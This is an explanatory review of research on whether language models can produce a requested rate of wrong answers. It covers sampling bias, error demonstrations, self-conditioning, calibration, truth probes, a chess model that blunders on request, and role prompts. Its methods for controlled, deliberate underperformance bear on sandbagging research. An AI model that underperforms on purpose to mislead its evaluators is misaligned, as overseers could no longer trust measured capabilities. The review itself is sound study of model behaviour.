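When a model makes several choices in a single reply, it can see the earlier ones and compensate for them. Yang and Zhang asked for two choices per reply, each of which was supposed to be "1" with probability p. The first choice followed the same step as before, but the second zigzagged. With p at 49%, the first choice was almost always "0" and the second almost always "1". Just above 50%, the first choice became "1", so the second fell back to "0". Neither choice had the right probability, but the average of the two was much closer to p.

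The researchers measured the remaining error as the area between the observed curve and the ideal straight line, scaled so that a perfect step scores 1 and perfect compliance scores 0. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average over all the choices in a reply scored 0.50 with two choices, 0.25 with three and 0.14 with ten.

These scores are close to what simple rounding would give. Two choices can only contain zero, one or two 1s, so the share of 1s must be 0%, 50% or 100%. If a model always used the count nearest to the target, its average would form a staircase around the ideal line. The score for a staircase with D choices is 1/D, which is 0.50 for two choices, 0.33 for three and 0.10 for ten. Gemini's score was almost exactly this for two choices and close to it for three and ten. Its improvement with longer replies therefore need not reflect a better grasp of chance, because more choices allow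 shares closer to the target.

Rounding would also explain why most models stayed so close to a single 1 in ten when the target was 15%. Qwen 3 instead produced no 1s in 98.8% of its replies. A quota can therefore fail when the target falls between two possible counts.

Jang and colleagues found further signs of quota-keeping when they asked GPT-4o for lists of different lengths. One target had five options at 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%. The distance from the target was 0.50 with one item per list, 0.30 with two, 0.20 with five and 0.01 with ten, which is the shortest list that can match these percentages exactly.

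The order of the items was also nearly the same across ten separate lists of 20 for the same target. For a fair coin, GPT-4o tended to alternate between heads and tails. West and Potts saw a related pattern in sequences of ten numbers from 0 to 10. A random sequence usually contains about three repeats, and the untuned models matched this, but the most common number of repeats in the tuned models was zero. At 70 billion parameters, some tuned models had more even totals than the untuned one because they avoided repeats.

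Longer replies bring new problems. When Gu, De and colleagues asked for 1,024 values in one reply, models often returned the wrong number of values, and some sequences repeated every ten items. Zhao and colleagues asked for 1,000 values in one reply. The best model passed on 40% of the distributions, but the median pass rate was 7%.

### What this predicts for deliberate errors

If a model chose its deliberate errors the way most of these models flip coins, then in separate calls it would make no deliberate errors for any target below 50%, and nearly every answer would be a deliberate error for any target above 50%. Suppose a model is wrong 8% of the time when it tries to be right and 95% of the time when it tries to be wrong. Its error rate would be 8% for both "get 20% wrong" and "get 40% wrong", and about 95% for "get 60% wrong". Research from March 2026 suggests a milder outcome, since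 it found that larger and newer models keep closer to low stated rates.

A model that only partly follows the stated odds could still hit an error target by accident. On the 70/30 target, GPT-5.4 gave the rarer answer in 23% of calls, about a quarter less often than it should have. Suppose a model fell short by the same proportion when asked to err on 20% of questions. It would deliberately get about 15% wrong, and ordinary mistakes on the rest would bring the total to about 21%. A tester who looked only at that total would conclude that the model could follow the instruction, but the same model would fall short of a 40% target.

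The coin-flip studies mostly repeated one prompt, whereas every quiz question is worded differently, and wording can change a model's choice. In their survey experiment, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options and the phrasing of the questions and prompts, which cut the distance to the real results from 0.46 to 0.36. Changes to spacing and punctuation made almost no difference. A model might therefore make deliberate errors on some quiz questions and not on others, even if it always treated any one question the same way. The errors would then fall on the same questions in every run, and their number would depend on the quiz as well as the stated rate. However, changing the words did not make Gemini 2.5 Pro's step at 49% more gradual, so variety alone may not be enough.

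If the user asks for all 100 answers in one reply, the model can aim for a set number of wrong answers. The stated rate should then affect the error count much more, although ordinary mistakes would still add to it. The planned errors might also come at regular intervals, like the heads and tails in GPT-4o's lists, so a pupil checking the worksheet could learn to look at every fifth answer.

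## Does showing a model mistakes work better than stating a rate?

A user who can't get a 20% error rate by asking for one could try giving the model examples with that error rate instead. The prompt might include 20 quiz questions with answers, four of them wrong, or a made-up conversation in which the model has already missed every fifth question. The wrong answers are evidence that more will follow, so a model trained to predict text may continue the pattern.

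*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on coin flips, where no answer is right or wrong. The researchers used small open models and read the probability of heads directly from each one. When the prompt stated how often the coin landed on heads, models without instruction tuning gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, whatever the stated rate. Instruction-tuned models did slightly better, mainly when the stated rate was 0% or 100%. When the prompt listed past flips instead, three flips brought the models noticeably closer to the intended rate, but even 100 did not get them to it.

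The models moved towards the displayed rate roughly as a Bayesian estimate would. Such an estimate starts from a prior belief, here worth α imaginary heads and β imaginary tails, and adds the k heads seen in n real flips:

P(heads) = (α + k) / (α + β + n)

Suppose the prior counts as 7 heads and 3 tails, and the coin's true rate of heads is 20%. The estimate starts at 70%, falls to 37% after 20 flips with 4 heads, and reaches 25% after 100 flips with 20 heads. Gupta and colleagues got a better fit by also giving older flips less weight, so a chance run of heads can pull the estimate away from the true rate again.

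Quiz answers are harder to influence this way, because training favours the right answer. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) varied the share of correct labels in a prompt's worked examples from 0% to 100%, and accuracy hardly changed. When every example was wrong, a model that copied the displayed rate would have got nearly everything wrong, but even GPT-J, an early open model that reacted more than most, lost only about 10% on classification tasks.

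Wrong examples have more effect when they follow a rule. In *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), the false labels swapped the categories consistently, and on most datasets the gap between GPT-J's accuracy with correct labels and with false ones widened as the number of examples grew. A model can learn a consistent swap as new names for the categories, but four scattered errors in 20 answers follow no rule it could learn. Some models may be unable to learn even a consistent swap, judging by the subtitle of *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), "Why Small LLMs Cannot Flip Their Labels".

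### How errors could feed on themselves

In a conversation, the model adds to the display with every answer, so one mistake could make the next more likely. A simple model of this has two states, a typical answer (right) and an unusual one (wrong). Let a be the chance of a wrong answer after a right one, and b the chance of a wrong answer after a wrong one. Over a long conversation, the share of wrong answers settles at:

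a / (a + 1 − b)

If a is 1%, the result depends almost entirely on how easily the model recovers.

| Chance of an error after an error (b) | Long-run error rate |
|---|---|
| 1% (earlier answers have no effect) | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 100% | 100% |

In the last row, every answer after the model's first mistake is also wrong. The model has a 37% chance of getting through 100 answers without a mistake, and less than a 1% chance of getting through 500. With any chance of recovery, it would not stay wrong permanently. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) raises the same objection to a well-known claim that language models' errors must compound. The claim assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one, and the predicted decline is much weaker without those assumptions.

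A model can also have a long-run error rate of 20% if its chance of error depends on its previous answer, for example 10% after a correct answer and 60% after a wrong one. Errors would then come in runs averaging two or three, and the total would vary more between conversations. In a set of 100 answers, the 95% range would be roughly 6 to 34 errors, compared with 12 to 28 for independent answers.

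### The "incorrectness cascades" of 2023

In 2023, a blogger tested whether a model could fall into such a spiral, which the blogger called an incorrectness cascade. The test used only a version of GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Each question asked the model to choose between two words, such as whether apples are red or blue. The prompt first showed a made-up history of up to ten other questions, all answered incorrectly. The blogger tried ten variants of the prompt, with 100 random selections of questions for each length of history.

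The first write-up, *Research Report*, found little effect. The model gave at most 14% wrong answers in nine of the ten variants, and the tenth told it to answer incorrectly. The blogger then found a bug that had labelled the earlier answers as system messages, which normally carry a developer's instructions, instead of as the model's own replies.

Correcting the label changed the results greatly. In seven of the ten variants, the model still made almost no errors after one or two wrong answers. Each further wrong answer raised the error rate by about 7 percentage points, and after ten it was above 60%. Two variants told the model to stick to one kind of answer, either by matching its earlier ones or by choosing at the start to be always right or always wrong. In those, four wrong answers raised the error rate above 90%.

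The bug had hidden the effect, but it also created an accidental comparison, in which the same false answers had much less influence when they did not appear to come from the model itself.

Telling the model to answer incorrectly also worked better than showing it wrong answers. With the instruction, it gave over 95% wrong answers even with no history. Without the instruction, a history of ten wrong answers in a row produced well under 100%. No history mixed right and wrong answers, so the experiment did not test a displayed error rate of 20%. But if two wrong answers alone barely affected the model, two among eight right ones would probably not have done more. The blogger also measured only the next answer, so the results do not show whether errors would have kept increasing over a real conversation.

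### Later tests

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, did vary the share of errors. They gave each model a dictionary that matched 100 common words to numbers. On each turn, the model had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. They made a chosen share of the earlier totals wrong and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had properly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so old errors did not automatically produce new ones.

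Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. With an error-free history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect at turn 100, but they too got worse when the history contained mistakes. The experiment shows that displayed errors raise the error rate, but not that the new rate matches the displayed one. The models' errors were also slips in arithmetic rather than deliberate wrong answers.

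By contrast, the Qwen3 reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, had stable accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer to the earlier totals. The researchers suggest this may be because reinforcement learning made the models focus on solving the task rather than continuing the text, and because the software removed the reasoning from previous turns. Asking ordinary models to think step by step did not have the same benefit.

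That protection doesn't seem to cover every task. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) repeated one question several times in the prompt, each time with the same wrong answer from the model. On spatial reasoning problems, this reduced the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 37%, even though Gemini could reason before answering. Smaller open models lost 10% to 42% after one wrong answer and 24% to 62% after five. But the models were mostly copying. In a test of seven small models with ten wrong answers in the history, 75% to 99% of their mistakes repeated the answer they had just seen. A quiz asks a new question each time, so the history contains no answer to that question for the model to copy.

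Nam and colleagues also tested whether it matters who gave the earlier answer. On controversial claims, the models reversed their position in 28% of replies when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier answer, and in 18% when it came from the user. This fits the comparison from the 2023 bug. But on the spatial problems, a wrong suggestion from the user hurt performance about as much as mistakes presented as the model's own.

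For quizzes, the closest measurements come from *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026). It tested three open models, including a reasoning version of Qwen3, on trivia questions in conversations where each model continued from its own answers. It measured how often right and wrong answers followed a right answer, and how often they followed a wrong one, which gives empirical values for a and b. The last column applies the long-run formula to those values.

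| Question set | Wrong after a right answer (a) | Wrong after a wrong answer (b) | Long-run error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 32% | 44% | 36% |
| Natural Questions | 62% | 74% | 70% |

In both sets, a wrong answer raised the chance that the next answer would also be wrong by 12 points. Two questions later, the expected difference is only about 1 point. Even the 12 points may overstate the effect, because similar questions were next to each other. A model that doesn't know one fact about a topic is more likely to miss the next, even if its earlier answers have no influence. Shuffling the topics made the increase smaller. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed patterns largely similar to those of the open models.

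Refusals were much more persistent. A model that had refused one harmful request refused the next about 90% of the time, compared with about a third of the time after complying with one. If the same applies to requests for false answers, a model that objects to the first may keep objecting.

The effect of showing a model its earlier replies also depends on the prompt. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models that were given either their own earlier replies or the correct ones. With short prompts, there was no clear difference on one measure of how closely replies matched the real dialogue. With one very detailed prompt, performance fell sharply when the models were given their own replies, because each bare "Roger" made another more likely.

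A history with 20% wrong answers might therefore raise a model's error rate, but it doesn't let a user set that rate, because the size of the change depends on the model, the task, the prompt and who appears to have made the mistakes. Examples worked better for the simulated pupils who had forgotten particular skills, but that prompt also specified which questions to miss. Training may also weaken the effect. Nam and colleagues treat it as a flaw, and models they trained on conversations with planted mistakes were less affected by it.

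### Keeping a quota in a long conversation

A model that follows an error quota has to compensate for its earlier error rate instead of continuing it. Suppose the target is 20 errors in 100 questions, and the model has made 14 by the halfway point. It can make only 6 errors in the last 50 questions, a rate of 12%. If it continued at the 28% rate shown in the conversation so far, it would finish with 28 errors. After a run of correct answers, the model needs to make more errors to meet the quota, but continuing the recent pattern would produce fewer.

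Deliberate errors could also make the honest attempts worse. The quiz model from earlier has a base error rate of 8%, so it needs about 13 deliberate errors in 100 answers to reach 20%. If seeing those errors in its history raised its base error rate to 12%, it would make about 10 ordinary mistakes instead of 7, and its total error rate would be about 23%. A tester who measured the base error rate in a conversation without deliberate errors would not anticipate this increase.

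The model also needs an accurate count. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off. The model processed a list of records and wrote the number processed so far in each answer. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps, but when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs. A count of errors is harder to keep, because it rises only on some questions and a quiz answer does not normally include it.

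Serval added 10 to one of the model's past counts, and 16 to 20 steps later the model was still counting from the false number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true count came before each new message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps.

This conflicts with one remedy for self-conditioning, which is to show the model only the most recent turns. Sinha and colleagues found that models did better this way because fewer old mistakes remained in view. But a model with a quota needs the earlier turns to count its errors, unless something else supplies the total.

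Hiding past errors from a model can make it less accurate. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 half-finished planning tasks that contained a wrong entry. They scored the models on the next few entries that needed filling in or correcting. The models got 66% of these right when given a truthful note about the mistake with the correct value, and 51% when given a note with no useful content. Rewriting the history as if the entry had always been correct, while leaving the entry itself wrong, lowered the share from 50% to 44%. For a quiz with a quota of wrong answers, this suggests keeping the deliberate errors in the history and labelling them, although the study did not test deliberate errors.

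## Does a model know which of its answers are right?

If a model is asked to get 20 of 100 answers wrong, the 20 must include both the mistakes it makes on purpose and those it makes while trying to be right. The model can label the deliberate mistakes, but it can label the others only if it can tell which answers they are. Meeting the quota therefore depends partly on how well the model can tell which of its answers are right.

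Language models may miss the target error rate because they have no stable way to tell right answers from wrong ones. That explanation doesn't distinguish between three abilities. A model might represent truth, with different internal activations for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain". It might judge its own answers, with less confidence in the ones that turn out wrong. Or it might predict its error rate over a set of questions, for example that it will miss about 17 out of 100.

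Hitting a target error rate depends most directly on knowing the base error rate, which determines how many deliberate mistakes to add. A model can know this rate without knowing which of its answers are wrong. For example, if a model with a base error rate of 17% is 83% confident in every answer, its confidence matches its accuracy but doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Another model with the same base error rate might be 99% confident in each right answer and 95% confident in each wrong one. It ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but its average confidence is 98.3%, which implies fewer than 2 mistakes per 100 answers when it actually makes 17.

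Researchers measure calibration and ranking separately. Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If a model is well calibrated on single answers, researchers can also calculate its error rate over the whole set from its average confidence, which good ranking alone does not allow.

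Representing truth matters for the deliberate mistakes, because a model needs some information about the right answer to avoid giving it.

### The early evidence

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), made the best-known early case for self-knowledge. It tested models of up to 52 billion parameters, all since superseded. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probability the largest models assigned to an option closely matched how often options with that probability were right. For open questions, the researchers had a model write an answer and then asked it for the probability that the answer was true. The largest model's probabilities distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones across trivia, arithmetic, word problems, coding and a word-completion task. They did so better when the prompt also included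 several of the model's other attempts at the question.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right, which is closer to what a target rate requires. After training on trivia, the models could partly separate the maths and coding questions they would get right from the ones they would miss. But the probabilities were poorly calibrated on these new tasks, so they didn't reliably show how many questions a model would miss. The researchers also found that two models of similar ability each predicted their own results somewhat better than the other's, so the predictions seem to reflect more than how hard a question is in general.

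Other researchers used probes to look for a representation of truth inside the model. The activations at one layer are a list of numbers, 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that a statement is true. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a truth direction.

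Marks and Tegmark reported such directions in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). Poulis, Crovella and Terzi write in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) that the directions carried over between topics and sentence structures, but that the 2023 study used only factual statements and looked only at particular layers. Related work, including *LLMs Know More Than They Show* by Orgad and colleagues (2025), looks for directions that track whether the model's own output is correct.

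Some errors can be detected before the model has written anything. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a small model from scratch on artificial word problems, each describing many quantities that depend on one another. After the model had read a problem, a probe could usually tell which quantities the solution would need. Sometimes the model later calculated a quantity it didn't need. In more than half of those cases, the probe showed that the model had represented the quantity as necessary before starting its solution.

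Wrong answers followed a similar pattern. Another probe, which read from the model's internal state whether a quantity was ready to be calculated, was right about 99% of the time overall. It was right only 57% to 77% of the time on the quantities where wrong solutions made their first mistake, because the internal state often contained the same mistake as the text.

These results are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they may seem. The researchers could see that the model's plan was mistaken because they knew the right answers. They did not find a separate signal that marked the plan as wrong. A model without such a signal could not count the mistake towards its quota of wrong answers.

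### Where truth probes fail

More recent tests show that a probe that works well on one kind of statement can fail on another. Poulis and colleagues tested four open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, focusing on Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on them from the fourth of the model's 32 layers. But between layers 4 and 10, it got negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia" almost exactly backwards. It had probably learned a surface feature of the sentences instead of truth. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled both forms well.

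Probes had more persistent trouble with changes in difficulty. Some statements were about how many cities in a list were in a given country. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, barely better than chance, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did much worse on sums with two or three.

Adding an instruction also changed the truth direction. When the prompt asked "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the direction was almost unrelated to the one found without the question. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions, so the change came mostly from asking for a judgement. None of these studies tested an instruction such as "get 20% wrong", but the result suggests that a probe trained without that instruction might not work with it.

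Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The probes transferred well between all five. The researchers then told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and counted true statements as the dishonest ones because the user expected false ones. Under that scoring, a probe that tracked literal truth would have an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations would have an AUROC near 1. The probes scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither reliably. They also did poorly when the model had changed its answer to agree with the user.

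A single probe trained on all the kinds of statement together did well on every kind, including the two where the other probes had failed, so the information was not missing. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have several truth directions, some general and some specific to a topic, and that a probe trained on one topic picks up a mixture of them.

The model may make little use of the general direction when choosing its answers, even though researchers can read a signal from it. When the researchers pushed Llama 3.1 8B's activations along topic-specific directions, most of them slightly strengthened the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones, but the general direction slightly weakened it.

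Probes for the correctness of a model's answers work somewhat better on ordinary quiz questions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that these probes usually failed on new tasks, but that probes trained on one of three factual question sets worked on the other two. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that more capable models represented truth more consistently when statements were negated, so some of the instability in small models may shrink as models improve.

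### How confidence compares with results

A user without access to a model's activations can ask how confident it is. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this with 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. A plan for a target error rate based on that confidence would have allowed for 12 ordinary mistakes in 100 answers, but the models made 21.

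The error varied with the difficulty of the questions. Models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test, where they averaged 58.6% correct, and nearly all were underconfident on easier science and reading questions. People show the same pattern, known as the hard-easy effect. One explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and moves less than accuracy does when the questions change. A fixed correction, such as subtracting 9 points from every estimate, would therefore make the underconfident cases worse.

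Michael and colleagues also built a test in which the true probabilities were known. A model had to predict a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then state the chance that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. On the hardest version, with a margin of one year, the models stated a 34.2% chance on average, but the true chance was 9.6%. Averaged over all the margins, the five reasoning models did much better than the six ordinary chat models.

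| Lifespan test | Average confidence | True average chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% |
| Chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% |

The reasoning models, which included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within a point of the truth on average, which is about as accurate as a target rate could require. But the test states the margin for each question, which indicates how hard the question is, and quiz questions rarely include that information. The models' successors may do better.

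Models seem to be better at ranking their answers than at putting a number on them. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions and had them state their confidence in each answer. The stated confidences ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other. These scores are high, but uncertain, because the models made only nine and eight errors. Asking for confidence again in equivalent words, with the answers unchanged, moved 4% to 9% of answers across an 80% confidence threshold. With so few errors, this could substantially alter a list of suspected mistakes.

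Meyer and colleagues also tried asking each question three more times and checking whether the answers agreed. This ranked answers less well, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790. One model gave the same wrong answer every time for four of its nine errors, and the other did so for two of its eight, so checking for agreement could not detect those errors.

A model's stated confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have written it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models how confident they were in each of a question's four options. The four figures should add up to 100%, but the totals ranged from about 135% to 243% when the user supplied the answer, and from 198% to 315% when it appeared as the model's own. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B was 30 points more confident in answers presented as its own, while the larger Qwen3 and Gemma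 3 models were less than 2 points more confident. This bias would make a model underestimate its ordinary mistakes in a quiz, where all the answers are its own.

Asking a model for its confidence before it answers avoids that bias but not overconfidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of success on each of 1,140 coding tasks before trying it, with extended reasoning switched off. Every model overestimated its overall success rate. More capable Claude models tended to be less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

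A model's estimate of a problem's difficulty can even fall when the problem becomes harder for it. *Wrong and More Confident* added an irrelevant passage, typically about 37 words long, to each of its economics problems. Accuracy fell by 12.3 percentage points on average, yet the models rated the longer problems as easier than the originals. Models that reason before answering lost about as much accuracy as the others.

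The base error rate also changes with the task, so a model can't learn it once and reuse it. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A model of errors in transformers*, gave three reasoning models repetitive tasks of different lengths, such as reversing a list or adding long numbers. Accuracy stayed close to 100% on short tasks and then dropped. They derived a formula for this that fitted most of the tasks well, though it failed completely on one. In a simple case, where an answer can go wrong in two independent ways, it becomes:

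error rate = e^(−k/c²)

Here c is the length of the task, and k depends on the model and the prompt. If k is 300, the error rate is 5% for tasks of length 10 and 17% for tasks of length 13. A model that estimated its error rate from the shorter tasks would underestimate it by more than a factor of three on the longer ones.

### Why scoring rewards guesses

Models may give wrong answers so confidently partly because of how developers score them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue this about hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by guessing and none by admitting ignorance, so guessing is the better strategy even when p is tiny, as it is for a stranger's birthday.

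"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that nine of ten widely used tests scored answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the lead author, and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Their account starts with pretraining. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model can make these errors and still be well calibrated. The researchers reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the pretrained model was well calibrated but became less so after reinforcement learning.

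Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in each question. With a threshold of 90%, a correct answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose 9, and "I don't know" would score 0. The expected score for answering is then:

p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

This is above zero only when p is greater than 90%, so a model would gain by holding back its weaker guesses.

The argument about incentives does not show that a model has no internal sense of doubt. A model could have good information about its uncertainty and still learn to answer as if it had none. But the argument does suggest two problems for someone who wants a chosen error rate. Models give wrong answers to questions they can't answer instead of declining, which raises the base error rate. And a test that counts only correct answers doesn't reward a model for knowing how many of its guesses will fail.

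### A chess model that plays badly on request

A model that gives a wrong answer when asked to perform poorly may have lost access to the relevant knowledge, or may have the knowledge and not act on it. These two cases are hard to tell apart in ordinary language, because it is difficult to list everything a question requires someone to know. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem in chess, where software can check both the quality of a move and the features of a position.

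They used Maia-2, a transformer, the general type of neural network that underlies language models. Its developers trained it to predict the move a human player would make, including mistakes. Maia-2 takes a position and the players' skill ratings, which fall into 11 categories from below 1100 to 2000 and above. Changing the rating changes the move it predicts without changing its weights.

The researchers collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blundered at the lowest rating, found the best move at higher ratings, and did not switch back. They defined a blunder as a move that cut the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. They chose these positions for the contrast between low and high ratings, so the results do not describe Maia-2's play in general.

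To measure knowledge, the researchers listed 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces or king safety, that are each either present in a position or absent. They trained probes to detect these concepts from Maia-2's activations at each skill setting. Average accuracy was about 96%, and accuracy for a typical concept varied by only 0.57 percentage points across the settings. Probes trained at one setting also worked at the others, with modest losses in accuracy. Maia-2 represented a threat to its queen about as clearly before ignoring it as before responding to it.

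But a probe can detect information that the model can't use. Jiao and colleagues therefore tested whether the model had enough information at the weak settings to choose strong moves. They froze the network except for its output layer, which turns the final activations into scores for each move and holds 8.2% of the weights. They retrained that layer separately for each of 71 concepts, then tested it on new positions. In another experiment, they left all the weights unchanged and amplified internal features linked to the relevant concept.

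| Skill rating | Best move found: original | With amplified features | With retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The retrained layer received the same activations as the original and could only weigh them differently, so the activations at the lowest setting must already have contained the information needed for the better moves. Amplifying randomly chosen features raised accuracy in the lowest band to only 16.3%, which suggests that the concept-related features mattered.

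Two checks make it less likely that retraining taught the output layer to play better chess. A layer retrained for one concept usually did worse than the original on positions involving other concepts, so retraining had not improved its play in general. And when the researchers trained the layer only on activations from the highest skill setting, it still found the best move 80.0% of the time in the lowest skill band.

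The study therefore shows that a network can make mistakes on request without losing the knowledge the researchers measured. They measured knowledge of features visible in a single position and did not test planning several moves ahead. The experiments also do not show exactly how the skill setting produces weaker moves, because the rating enters the network well before the output layer.

Language models may work differently. Maia-2 learned from a huge number of human games labelled by rating, while a prompt that asks a language model for mistakes relies on what the model learned in more general training. Jiao and colleagues say their experiments do not show that language models use the same mechanism, or that weak answers are deliberate concealment. The study also provides no evidence about self-assessment. Maia-2's task is to predict human moves, so a blunder at a low rating can be a correct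 prediction. Maia-2 does not have to recognise the blunder as an error or estimate how many blunders it makes.

### The cost of misjudging the base error rate

Even a model that could choose questions at random and always be wrong on purpose would miss its target if it misjudged its base error rate. Suppose its true base error rate is 17%, about the same as the strongest model's on the economics problems, but it believes the rate is 5%. The user asks for 30% wrong answers, and the deliberate error rate is close to 100%. Using its mistaken belief, the model calculates the share of questions to miss on purpose:

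q = (30 − 5) / (100 − 5) = 26.3%

It then makes ordinary mistakes on 17% of the remaining 73.7%, which adds 12.5 points and brings the total to 38.8%. With the correct base error rate, the model would have given deliberately wrong answers 15.7% of the time and reached 30%.

In general, the overshoot is the share of honest attempts multiplied by the mistake in the estimate:

overshoot = (1 − q) × (true e0 − believed e0)

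In the example, that is 0.737 × 12, or about 9 points. The overshoot is larger for low targets because the model answers more of the questions honestly.

| Target | Deliberate share chosen | Error rate achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% | 21.4% |
| 20% | 15.8% | 30.1% |
| 30% | 26.3% | 38.8% |
| 60% | 57.9% | 65.1% |

An underconfident model makes fewer errors than instructed. Because of the hard-easy effect, the same model could make too many errors on a hard quiz and too few on an easy one under the same instruction.

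A user could look for this problem by asking the model to predict its score. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) gave models a batch of questions and asked how many they could answer correctly, from 0 to 10. The difference between the predicted and real scores shows the model's bias on that batch, though the bias may be different on a harder one.

Marking a sample of honest answers is more dependable. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) estimated models' accuracy on a task from a few labelled examples. For every model tested, the estimates got closer to the accuracy on the remaining questions as the number of examples grew. If the true base error rate is 17%, an estimate from 100 marked answers has a standard error of just under 4 percentage points. For a target of 30%, a mistake of that size would move the result by about 3 points, compared with 9 in the example.

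The claim that models have no stable notion of right and wrong is too broad. Models hold information about what is true and which of their answers are doubtful, although a probe or confidence score that works on one topic or prompt may fail on another. They lack a dependable estimate of their own error rate on a new set of questions. Reasoning models came close to one on the lifespan test, where the difficulty was clear from the questions themselves, but in a quiz it may not be.

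## Does giving the model a role work better than giving it a rate?

A user who wants believable mistakes can give the model a role, meaning a described person or character to answer as, instead of an error rate. For example, instead of "get 20% wrong", the prompt could tell the model to answer as a ten-year-old pupil would, and the number of mistakes would follow from that.

A model given the role of a pupil has a rule for every question, which is to answer as that pupil would, but the role doesn't set the total number of errors. A stated error rate does set the total, but it doesn't specify which questions to miss or which wrong answers to give.

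Suppose two pupils, Anna and Ben, both score 70% on a ten-question quiz whose last three questions ask for the sum of two fractions. Anna understands all the material but is careless, with a 30% chance of a slip on any question. Ben is careful, but he adds fractions by adding the top numbers and adding the bottom numbers, so he gets 2/6 for 1/2 + 1/4. His rule always gives a wrong answer, because the true sum is larger than both fractions and his result never is.

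| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Questions missed on this quiz | 2, 5 and 9 | 8, 9 and 10 |
| Answer to 1/2 + 1/4 | Usually 3/4 | Always 2/6 |
| Expected score if six of the ten questions are fraction sums | 70% | 40% |

If p₁ to p_N are the chances that a pupil misses each of N questions, the pupil's expected error rate is their average:

E = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

Anna has a 30% chance of getting each of ten questions wrong. Ben is certain to get three of them wrong and the other seven right. Their chances of error both average 30%, so the instruction "get 30% wrong" fits either pupil.

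Ben should be the easier role for a language model. Each of his answers follows from the question, so the model doesn't have to make random choices or keep a running count, and it can answer the questions in separate calls. Anna's role includes an instruction to get 30% of questions wrong, and most models follow statistical instructions like this poorly. A role avoids that difficulty only if it determines the answer to each question.

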